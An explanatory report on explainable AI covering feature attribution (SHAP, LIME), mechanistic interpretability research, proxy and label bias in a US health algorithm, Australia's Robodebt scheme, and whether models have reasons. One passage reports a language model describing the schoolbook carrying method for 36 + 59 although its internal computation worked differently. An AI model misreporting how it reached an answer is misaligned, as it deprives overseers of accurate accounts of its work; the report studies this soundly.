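A student with a very respectable record applied for a master's in notarial law through a separate platform for master's courses and was rejected. She felt that the university had ignored her plan to become a notary, her motivation and her internships in the profession. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book on Parcoursup appeals which reports that the rules forbid selecting master's students by grades, but that the director of one law programme said grades were used in practice. The platform records a "satisfactory level" for rejected candidates and an "excellent level" for those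 admitted. If grades decided the matter, these labels conceal the real answer to "why them and not me?" Even if the university had told the student about the grades, she could still have asked why they should matter more than her internships.

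## Levels at which a model's output can be explained

An applicant who wants only a causal explanation could get several true ones, none of which would yet justify the refusal. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can analyse anything that processes information. The computational level covers the system's task, meaning what it works out and for what purpose. The algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, whose task is addition. It may add the last digits first and carry, using either metal wheels or electronic circuits.

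The loan model's task is to estimate from someone's file how likely they are to default. In the simplest version, its algorithm multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and its physical realisation is whatever chips the lender uses. Moving the model to new servers should leave the applicant's score at 0.8, but replacing the formula with a neural network may change the score even though the task is the same.

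Lower-level explanations are more detailed but not always better. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, applies Marr's levels to AI and points out that people can explain how a program functions without describing electrons moving through a processor. People can also describe a system as if it had beliefs and aims, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Whether a prediction model has either is disputed.

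The philosopher Kathleen Creel instead distinguished three kinds of knowledge a person can have about a program in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). Functional transparency is knowledge of the overall algorithm, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Someone with functional transparency about the loan model knows that recent defaults raise the score. With structural transparency, they might also know that the code treats a default as recent for 24 months. With run transparency, they could discover that the program read this applicant's income as 90 euros instead of 900, a mistake they couldn't find by examining the formula or the code.

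Developers can have all of a neural network's code and weights, and a log of every calculation in a run, and still lack functional transparency. They may not be able to describe in general terms what the network does with a default.

### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution avoids this difficulty by looking only at how the output changes when the inputs do. The most popular version uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to work out how much each player contributes to a joint result. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob, so if she books the car it costs 10 dollars, and Bob adds another 10 when he joins. If Bob books first it costs 15, and Alice adds 5. The total is 20 either way, but each person's contribution depends on who went first. The Shapley value is the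 average over the possible orders:

Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5

Bob: (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5

To explain a loan score, we treat the inputs as the passengers and the score as the fare. We start from the average score, 0.4. Suppose the applicant's stable job lowers the score by 0.1 no matter when we count it. If we count low income before the defaults, it might add 0.25 and the defaults another 0.25. If we count the defaults first, they might add 0.35 and low income only 0.15. Either order brings the score to 0.9, and including the job lowers it to 0.8.

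| | Adds when counted first | Adds when counted second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Bob | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Low income | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Two defaults | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

The 0.2 and 0.3 in the applicant's sum are these averages. The 0.3 averages two different effects of the defaults, so an applicant who sees only the sum can't tell that the defaults matter less once the model has the income.

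Statisticians were already using Shapley values to compare variables in ordinary regressions when Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, which approximates these values for any model. It has to approximate because the number of possible orders of the inputs grows very fast. Three inputs have six orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. There is also no obvious way to leave an input out, since a credit model usually needs some figure for income. SHAP typically fills the gap with values from other people's files and averages the resulting scores. Developers can draw those values from everyone or only from people who resemble the applicant in other respects, and the choice can change the attributions for the same score.

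Another widely used method, LIME, dates from 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real file. The formula is usually linear, so the explanation consists of one coefficient for each input. Babic and colleagues imagine two applicants to the same lender, Steve and Stacey, and point out that their explanations would have different coefficients, because a straight line can follow a curve closely near one point but not along its whole length.

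For example, suppose a model uses only income and estimates risk as 720 divided by monthly income in euros (for incomes above 720). For an applicant who earns 900 euros, the estimated risk is 0.8 and falling at a rate of about 0.09 per 100 euros. For one who earns 3,000 euros, it is 0.24 and falling at less than 0.01 per 100 euros. LIME would give the first applicant a large coefficient for income and the second a tiny one, and each would be about right near that applicant's income. But the first applicant's coefficient would be badly wrong for someone with a much higher income. The line that fits at 900 euros reaches zero risk at 1,800 euros, where the model's estimate is 0.4.

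Babic and colleagues doubt that a formula fitted afterwards to one person's case is an explanation. They say that LIME and SHAP each give one way the inputs could add up to the observed output, without revealing the model's internal workings. They're right about the internal workings, but a formula that fits well does show how the score would change if the applicant's file were slightly different, which is a causal fact about the model that the applicant may want to know.

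### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the computations inside a neural network. When a network runs, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that represent something, such as a city or a disease. They call these patterns features, though the same word can also mean a model's inputs, such as income. A circuit is a group of connected features that activate or suppress one another to produce an output.

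Much of this work is on language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic. Single neurons in language models often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons. They labelled features by looking at the text that activated them. They could then graph which features influenced which others for a particular prompt, leaving out the weaker connections.

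Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers changed the activity of features in the real model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route that bypassed the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

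The researchers also tested a simple medical case, which is closer to a real decision. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active, and pregnancy and blood pressure had contributed most to activating them. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits the other candidate diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The graph was less clear in another medical case, where the model suggested asking a breathless patient about chest pain. Features for heart attacks and similar emergencies were active, but the symptoms in the prompt contributed only weakly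 to activating them.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They charted when each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found that the model used two routes in parallel.

One route estimates the rough size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. The other route computes the last digit exactly. A feature for a second number ending in 9 leads to one for adding something that ends in 9. This leads to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

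The same table entry, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so the model again needed to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature performs this addition.

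The researchers then had the model answer the original sum in one word and asked it how it had got 95. Its reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for this version of the question showed the same features as before. The reply correctly shows why the answer is 95 but misdescribes how the model produced it. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them as training adjusted its weights to give correct answers.

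### How much researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A more complete graph might not help much. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, credits mechanistic interpretability with finding causes within a network, but argues that people can't make sense of billions of small components unless researchers group them into larger ones.

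An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that feature attribution, several methods for finding internal features and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is.

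Others have become more hopeful. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to think networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs, when positive and negative activity were counted separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is right, researchers may not need a substitute model to find readable parts, but they would still have to work out how thousands of those parts combine to produce a given output.

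Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards research that could help with AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading the models' output. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

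Some newer tools translate internal activity directly into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further by generating whole paragraphs. They train two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of a pattern of activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and the trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

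This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them. In one test, a model was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the change back into activity and added it to the model. About half the time, the couplet changed as intended. The descriptions also contain false details. If a text refers to a royal dynasty, the description may wrongly state that the text names a particular king. The researchers therefore rely more on recurring themes than on details, which limits how much a single description can help explain a single output.

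### Where the model's rules came from

In one case, these descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to a cause in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language well before it wrote anything in the language. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The model's internal activity helped explain why a particular reply was in Russian, and the faulty examples why the model had the tendency at all.

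For a lender's model, the attribution shows that two defaults added 0.3, and a study of the network's circuits might show how it combined them with income. To explain why the model came to treat defaults this way, the lender would have to describe the past borrowers in its records and the choices its developers made. The developers may have counted a late payment as a default after 90 days rather than 30, or included credit history but not illness. The lender had repayment records only for people it had lent money to. With different choices, the same training procedure could have produced different weights and a different score for this applicant.

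The history of the model that penalised surnames beginning with K could also explain the penalty. Perhaps one branch lent carelessly in a town where such names are common. An examiner could find the penalty in the weights but would need the records to trace it to that branch.

Karimi sorts questions about AI by whether they concern the world that produced the data, the model, or a single output. The question of why most successful applicants are men is about the world, a question about the weights is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one output. A lender that answers the first question by listing the model's weights has explained the model instead of the world that produced the data.

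Yao adds a social level to Marr's three, covering how people use a model and whom it affects. Yao's "role-explanations" belong to this level and are meant to justify using the model. In this report's terms, they are causal explanations only where they describe how the institution came to use the model and what staff do with its scores. A lender that has kept the relevant records can describe these things, along with its data and design choices, even if nobody understands the network's internal computations.

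## Whether knowing the mechanism shows that a decision was warranted

Even if the lender could explain its model completely, from the history of the training data to the circuits that turned two defaults into an extra 0.3, without a norm the explanation couldn't prove that the refusal was warranted. But facts can be good evidence for a conclusion without proving it, so a full causal explanation might still help people a lot in judging whether a decision was right.

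### Proxies and what they stand for

Models seldom have access to the facts that make a decision correct under the standard that applies to it, and usually use proxies instead. A causal explanation of a model's output may therefore list only proxies and omit everything that makes the decision correct.

Some philosophers illustrate this with an imaginary case they call Chemo. Dave, a patient with late-stage cancer, has only a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably cause appetite loss, nausea and mouth ulcers. Food is central to his culture, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy meals with his community. Palliative care, which aims at comfort, suits his values better, though he doesn't see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because Dave belongs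 to a particular ethnic group.

In this case, ethnicity correlates with several features that make a decision correct, including Dave's preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. An accurate causal explanation would show Susan that his ethnicity counted towards palliative care, but it wouldn't mention food. Susan knows about Dave's background but has overlooked how much it matters here, and she finds no mistake when she rechecks her reasoning. She needs someone to point out what meals mean to him. The causal explanation could even do harm if Dave rejected good advice because it seemed to rest on a stereotype.

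In the example, palliative care is right for Dave, but Susan has to decide without knowing that. If she learns that the system relied on ethnicity, she has a good reason to ask whether Dave shares the preferences common in his community. He might gladly put up with mouth ulcers for a few more years of life. Susan can therefore use the causal explanation to work out what to check, although it doesn't establish whether the recommendation is right.

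American health systems relied on a proxy that turned out much worse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes meant to give people with complex health needs extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which seemed a convenient substitute for need because sick people generally cost more to treat.

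However, Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

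A list of the inputs behind one patient's score wouldn't have revealed the problem. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes, so an examiner who checked only those predictions would have found little wrong. Statisticians call this problem label bias because the label, the outcome that developers train a model to predict, misrepresented the outcome they cared about.

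Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and other evidence of how ill the patients were. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer then confirmed the finding on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness. This version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. They achieved this by changing what the algorithm predicted, and didn't need to make it easier to interpret.

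A thorough causal explanation of the scores would include the decision to predict cost. But it wouldn't include the fact that spending understated the needs of Black patients, which is a fact about American health care. It also wouldn't show that extra care ought to go to the neediest. The health systems wanted to reach the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs. If that assumption were false, need would itself be a flawed proxy for benefit.

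### Rules that people can follow but not evaluate

Proxies would be less of a problem if people could read a rule and see what it was tracking. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain why people often can't. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work out how it will treat a given case. A model is non-intuitive if people can follow its rules but can't make sense of the statistical relationships behind them. Researchers can make a model less inscrutable by using fewer variables, or by ensuring that a rise in an input always moves the output in the same direction, but the variables may still not seem relevant.

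Suppose the lender's simple formula also added 0.1 for applicants who typed their names entirely in capital letters, and the lender disclosed this. Anyone could calculate the effect on their own score, but they would struggle to say whether the rule was acceptable. People who type in capitals may be careless with both forms and bills, or many of them may have grown up using another alphabet, so that the rule mainly penalises immigrants. The formula and the applicant's score would be the same in either case.

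Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge a rule by intuition, which they call the "unacknowledged bridge between a descriptive account and a normative evaluation". One model they discuss, which predicted complications from pneumonia, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. To a doctor, that is obviously a bad guide to who is in danger, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma monitored their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got more attention when they arrived. A hospital that treated them as low-risk might have withdrawn the care that was keeping them alive. Disclosing the rule seems enough to discredit it only because readers already know about asthma.

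Intuition can also be too easily satisfied. Another famous model was meant to distinguish wolves from huskies, but LIME showed that it relied mainly on snow in the background of the photos. The usual explanation is that wolves are more likely to live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had appeared in the snow until they looked it up. They suspect that the explanation would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

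Many rules are neither obviously right nor obviously wrong. Selbst and Barocas ask what a doctor should think if the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. They also mention a finding that employees stay longer in their jobs if they have installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer. An executive at the company involved suggested that these employees are informed consumers who make active choices. He may be right, but people can invent a similar explanation for almost any correlation.

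When intuition gives no answer, people fall back on a default. The computer scientists who studied the pneumonia and wolf models looked for obvious mistakes, which leaves merely strange rules in place. Some legal scholars would instead reject rules that nobody can explain. Pauline Kim, for example, would make it illegal to use a model that disadvantages a protected group if the correlation behind it is unexplained. Either default will sometimes be wrong, and the problem is worse for machine learning, which people value partly because it finds patterns they would never have thought of.

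Requiring models to use causes instead of correlations wouldn't solve this, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising. Selbst and Barocas suggest that developers should document why they built a model as they did, including which alternatives they rejected. Such records could show whether anyone had investigated the rule about capital letters. If the developers had been careful, the records would be some evidence for the rule, though careful developers can still choose a bad rule.

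### Australia's automated welfare debts

Knowing the mechanism can be much more useful for showing that a decision was unwarranted than for showing that it was warranted. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, it averaged the employer's figure over the period the employer had given. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system raised a debt.

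The Royal Commission's findings (2023) describe the flaw in this method. By law, a recipient's entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it. But employers could report earnings for the whole financial year without saying when the person had worked, and the system divided the total equally among all 26 fortnights.

Take someone who earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. This person earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and correctly declared no income while claiming. The system assumes 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 that brought nothing. To see how large a debt might result, suppose that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. (These rates are invented.)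 On an income of 1,000 dollars, the benefit would fall by

(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = 450

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to 5,850 dollars. The government also added a 10% penalty, which brings the bill to 6,435 dollars for someone who owes nothing. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have put all the income in the correct half of the year and found no debt.

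Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few recipients did. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives government figures for 2010–11 to 2018–19. Under 3% of people on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The figure was around 5% for Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when they earned at least 200 dollars a fortnight more or less than their average.

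By late January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had assessed. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. It later refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling 1.751 billion dollars.

The case against these debts needs only a few premises:

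1. The government raised the debts because of averaged income, without other evidence of what people had earned in each fortnight.
2. An average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless their income was steady.
3. The government may demand repayment only if it has adequate evidence that the person's actual fortnightly income was too high for the benefit they received.

The demands were therefore unwarranted, at least where the government had no evidence of a steady income. Nobody needs to see a payslip to conclude this, and the conclusion applies to a huge number of decisions at once. However, the Royal Commission accepted that some of these people probably had been overpaid, and only better evidence of their earnings could have shown how much they owed.

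The philosophers who devised Chemo think that whether a decision meets the right standards depends on the facts about the person and the available evidence, and that knowing how the output came about has no bearing on this. Robodebt is a difficult case for their view because the relevant standard required a certain kind of evidence, and people had to know how the system worked to see that the government didn't have it.

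The argument also doesn't depend on how generous welfare should be. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes the ethical norms behind a decision from the factual beliefs that decision-makers combine with them. Someone could support recovering overpayments and still see that the government had no good grounds for believing that a person who was out of work for a fortnight had earned $1,000 in that time.

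### Whether better interpretability would have helped

Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, so nobody needed new methods for understanding neural networks to see what was wrong with it. But recipients needed the government to tell them about the calculation. The debt notices gave no explanation, and people who appealed to a tribunal found it almost impossible to work out what had happened from the official documents. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) observes, nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never on record. Recipients face much the same obstacle when officials keep a rule to themselves. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

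Disclosure might well have ended the scheme sooner, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the rules and concluded in 2017 that they accurately reflected the law. The Ombudsman knew about the averaging but was wrong about whether the law allowed it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. When the Ombudsman obtained this advice, officials falsely claimed that the department had since changed its process to address the concern. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman.

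Even if researchers had traced every step by which the American health-care algorithm predicted costs, they would still have needed medical records to find that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

Interpretability could matter more to a lender that uses a large neural network. The network might contain an unnoticed penalty for surnames beginning with K, spread over thousands of weights. With better tools, an examiner might find the penalty and show that some refusals were indefensible. If a thorough search found no such penalty, the lender would have ruled out one objection to its decisions, but applicants could still raise others.

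### What each conclusion requires

This asymmetry arises because a decision usually has to meet several conditions to be warranted. For a loan refusal, the applicant's file must be accurate, the predictions reliable and the cut-off defensible, and there must be no stronger reason to lend. An applicant can show that the refusal was unwarranted by showing that any one of these conditions fails, while the lender has to show that they all hold. Huang and Grote distinguish epistemic justification, which concerns whether a model's output is reliable, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being. Knowing how a model works may help a lender with the epistemic part, for example by showing that the model doesn't rely on a quirk of the training data, but it helps less with the moral part.

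Some decisions are exceptions because the norm that applies to them is about the procedure itself, so describing the procedure provides most of the justification. If a fair lottery is the right way to distribute some vaccines, showing that the draw was random is enough to show that the result was warranted. Similarly, if the law defines a benefit by a formula, an agency can establish the amount due by showing that it used the right formula and the right figures. In both cases, someone still has to defend the use of the lottery or the formula.

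It is also easy to confuse what researchers can't show yet with what no causal explanation could ever show. The claims below are all reasons for doubting that knowing how a model reached a decision shows that the decision was warranted, but they rest on different premises.

| Claim | Premise it needs | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| An examiner can't tell whether a large network used an unacceptable factor | Current methods leave much of the network unexplained | Better interpretability |
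| The list of inputs leaves out what makes the decision correct | The data contain only proxies | Better data, such as a record of what Dave wants |
| Inspecting the model can't show whether a proxy is a good one | That depends on facts about people outside the model | Research on those people, as in the health-care study |
| A complete causal explanation can't by itself establish that a decision was warranted | Warrant depends on a norm, and describing what happened doesn't establish one | Nothing, though people can supply and defend the norm separately |

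The first three limits could all shrink. Future models may use far richer data, and researchers may one day show that a network represents medical need itself and ranks patients by it. The complaint about proxies would no longer apply to that network. But a patient near the bottom of the list could still ask why treatment should go to those who need it most instead of those who would benefit most, and showing that the network ranks patients by need wouldn't answer that question.

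## Whether a prediction model has reasons or only causes

A lender might tell the refused applicant, "The model refused you because of your defaults." If a loan officer had made the decision, most people would take a sentence like this to give the officer's reason, but it is less clear whether it can give a machine's reason. Sandis accepts that a robot's programming and surroundings explain the causes of its behaviour, then asks whether the robot can also act in the light of considerations that it takes to favour an action. The defaults added 0.3 to the score, so the lender's sentence is true as a statement of cause. The dispute is about whether the defaults were also the model's motivating reason.

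The sentence also attributes the refusal to the model, but the model only gave a score of 0.8, and the lender refused the loan. So if the model had a reason for anything, it was a reason to *expect* a default, which philosophers call an epistemic reason. A reason to refuse is a practical reason, and it doesn't follow from the epistemic one. A charity that lends to people whom banks turn away could treat the same 0.8 as a reason to approve.

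### Treating the model as if it had beliefs

Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we rely on what its parts are for, as a mechanic does when consulting a diagram of a chainsaw. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. We could in principle predict a chess computer's move by following the electrons or reading millions of lines of code, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, rank the legal moves from best to worst, and expect one of the top few.

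For Dennett, anything that people can usefully predict in this way across a lot of its behaviour is an "intentional system", whatever it is like inside. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, uses this idea to defend simplified explanations of neural networks against the complaint that they leave out how the network really works. The main argument has three premises:

1. People assess a human official's decision from a short account of the official's beliefs and goals, without asking for a brain scan.
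2. A model that takes the official's place does the same job, and its workings are about as hard to follow as a human brain.
3. Unless there is some special reason to treat them differently, we should hold both to the same standard.

So a short account in terms of beliefs and goals should often be enough for the model too, as long as it lets people predict the model's behaviour. Zerilli adds this condition because an account that names the factors that actually produced a decision ought to let us predict the same result if events were replayed. The account doesn't have to be perfect, but it should be at least as good a guide as the explanations human officials give.

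Zerilli gives the example of a neural network that classifies a prisoner's risk of reoffending from 80 facts about the prisoner. Its "beliefs" would include those facts and the generalisations it learned in training, perhaps that anyone over 21 whose offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. With a few rules like this, we could predict that the network will classify a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 as low-risk. Real systems can be nearly this predictable. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a risk tool with 137 variables was predictable from just a person's age and number of previous convictions.

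Zerilli admits that the network's desire, "assign a risk score", is rather trivial compared with a person's, but sees an advantage in this. The network has no ulterior motives to uncover, such as the secret gain a parole officer might get from a prisoner's release.

Zerilli claims only that something in the interpretation of a machine plays the part that beliefs play in the interpretation of a person, not that machines literally have beliefs. The account gives someone who already knows the standards of good lending or fair sentencing what they need to judge the decision, but it doesn't justify anything by itself.

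Zerilli makes two further concessions that greatly weaken the idea that the model has reasons. The first is that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs or goals would work just as well if it were equally short and predictive. The second concerns a model that uses age and criminal history, both correlated with race, but not race itself. Zerilli accepts that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicted the scores. Race can't have been a consideration the model relied on, because it wasn't an input. Zerilli's argument is therefore best read as a defence of brief, predictive explanations. Telling an applicant that "the model believes that people with recent defaults don't repay" is worthwhile if it helps them predict scores, but a plain statement of the rule would probably help as much.

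#### Whether people are just as opaque

The second premise has some support from psychology. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly swapped the pictures. Most participants didn't notice and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. If people invent reasons like this, it seems unfair to demand more of machines.

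Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that when people report a reason, they often also commit themselves to it and then try to think and act accordingly. If a loan officer says that she refused someone because of two defaults, her colleagues can hold her to that reason. She may well treat the next applicant with two defaults the same way, partly because she said it. Even if her statement began as a guess about her motives, it can become a better guide to her decisions after she has made it.

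Explanation methods such as LIME have no such effect. They can report that the defaults mattered, but they don't change the model. Someone could answer that the model hardly needs to regulate itself, since an identical file will get an identical score until somebody changes the weights. But the model may still depart from the explanation, because the next applicant's file may fall where LIME's simple formula no longer fits. Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent for this reason, which weakens the second premise but doesn't show that people are generally better decision-makers.

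### Reasons for the person who has to decide

A different argument starts from the needs of the people who use these systems. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary personnel manager, Herbert, who makes the final decision with advice from a hiring system. Herbert has picked April as one of the three best applicants. She has good grades from Yale, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The system places her in the top ten but not the top three, and gives no explanation.

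Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. An organisation he trusts has certified the system, but he knows that such systems can have hidden biases, and April is a Black woman. The system may be biased against her, or it may have detected that applicants with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice to keep or drop April is arbitrary. If he drops her and the system was biased, he has discriminated against her without being able to know it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination, because people are responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing under the relevant description.

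One objection is that Herbert and the system will usually agree. Baum and colleagues answer that the system would then be pointless, since it can improve Herbert's decisions only by disagreeing with him. Another objection is that Herbert could follow whichever of them has the better track record. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but reply that the records may be equally good and that it is hard to establish how often anyone has found the best applicant.

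They therefore want systems to supply motivating reasons, which Herbert can compare with his own. They define these loosely, as information that plays a certain role in determining the output. The system doesn't have to be aware of anything. Herbert could then find out whether he and the system disagree about the facts, such as how much experience April has, or about what those facts support.

Suppose the system and Herbert both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system no longer counts the Yale degree in April's favour, and counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, also disregards the degree, but he likes the bribe because it suggests a rich and well-connected family. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he couldn't tell whether the bribe had cancelled the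 value of the degree, counted against her directly, or both. He needs to know what role each fact played and how much weight the system gave it.

This is a good account of what a useful explanation should contain, but everything in it could be causal information. For a model, one fact cancelling another means that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the loan model, the effect of the defaults was weakened rather than cancelled, as they added less to the score once the model had the applicant's income. Herbert can use such facts as reasons even if the system had no reasons itself.

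Baum and colleagues go further. They think that people could produce good enough reason explanations even for systems that may have no decision process in the relevant sense, by interpreting the systems' behaviour from outside. Yet they say that a reason explanation should cite information that actually contributed to the output, not confabulations. An outside interpretation could meet that requirement only if someone had checked it against what affects the output, which again requires causal evidence.

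### What a motivating reason requires

Graff (2025) criticizes both proposals in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Graff divides philosophical theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits black-box models.

On causal and dispositional theories, such as Donald Davidson's, a reason explanation cites states of the agent that cause the action or dispose the agent to perform it. But many causes aren't reasons. Someone who acts for a motivating reason also takes it to count in favour of what they do, which Graff calls a normative attitude. It is unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. The loan model is disposed to produce higher scores for files with more defaults. A kitchen scale is also disposed to show a higher number when someone adds flour, but nobody thinks the scale takes the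 flour to favour the higher number. The loan model is much more complicated, but anyone who claims it has reasons would have to explain what in that complexity gives it a normative attitude.

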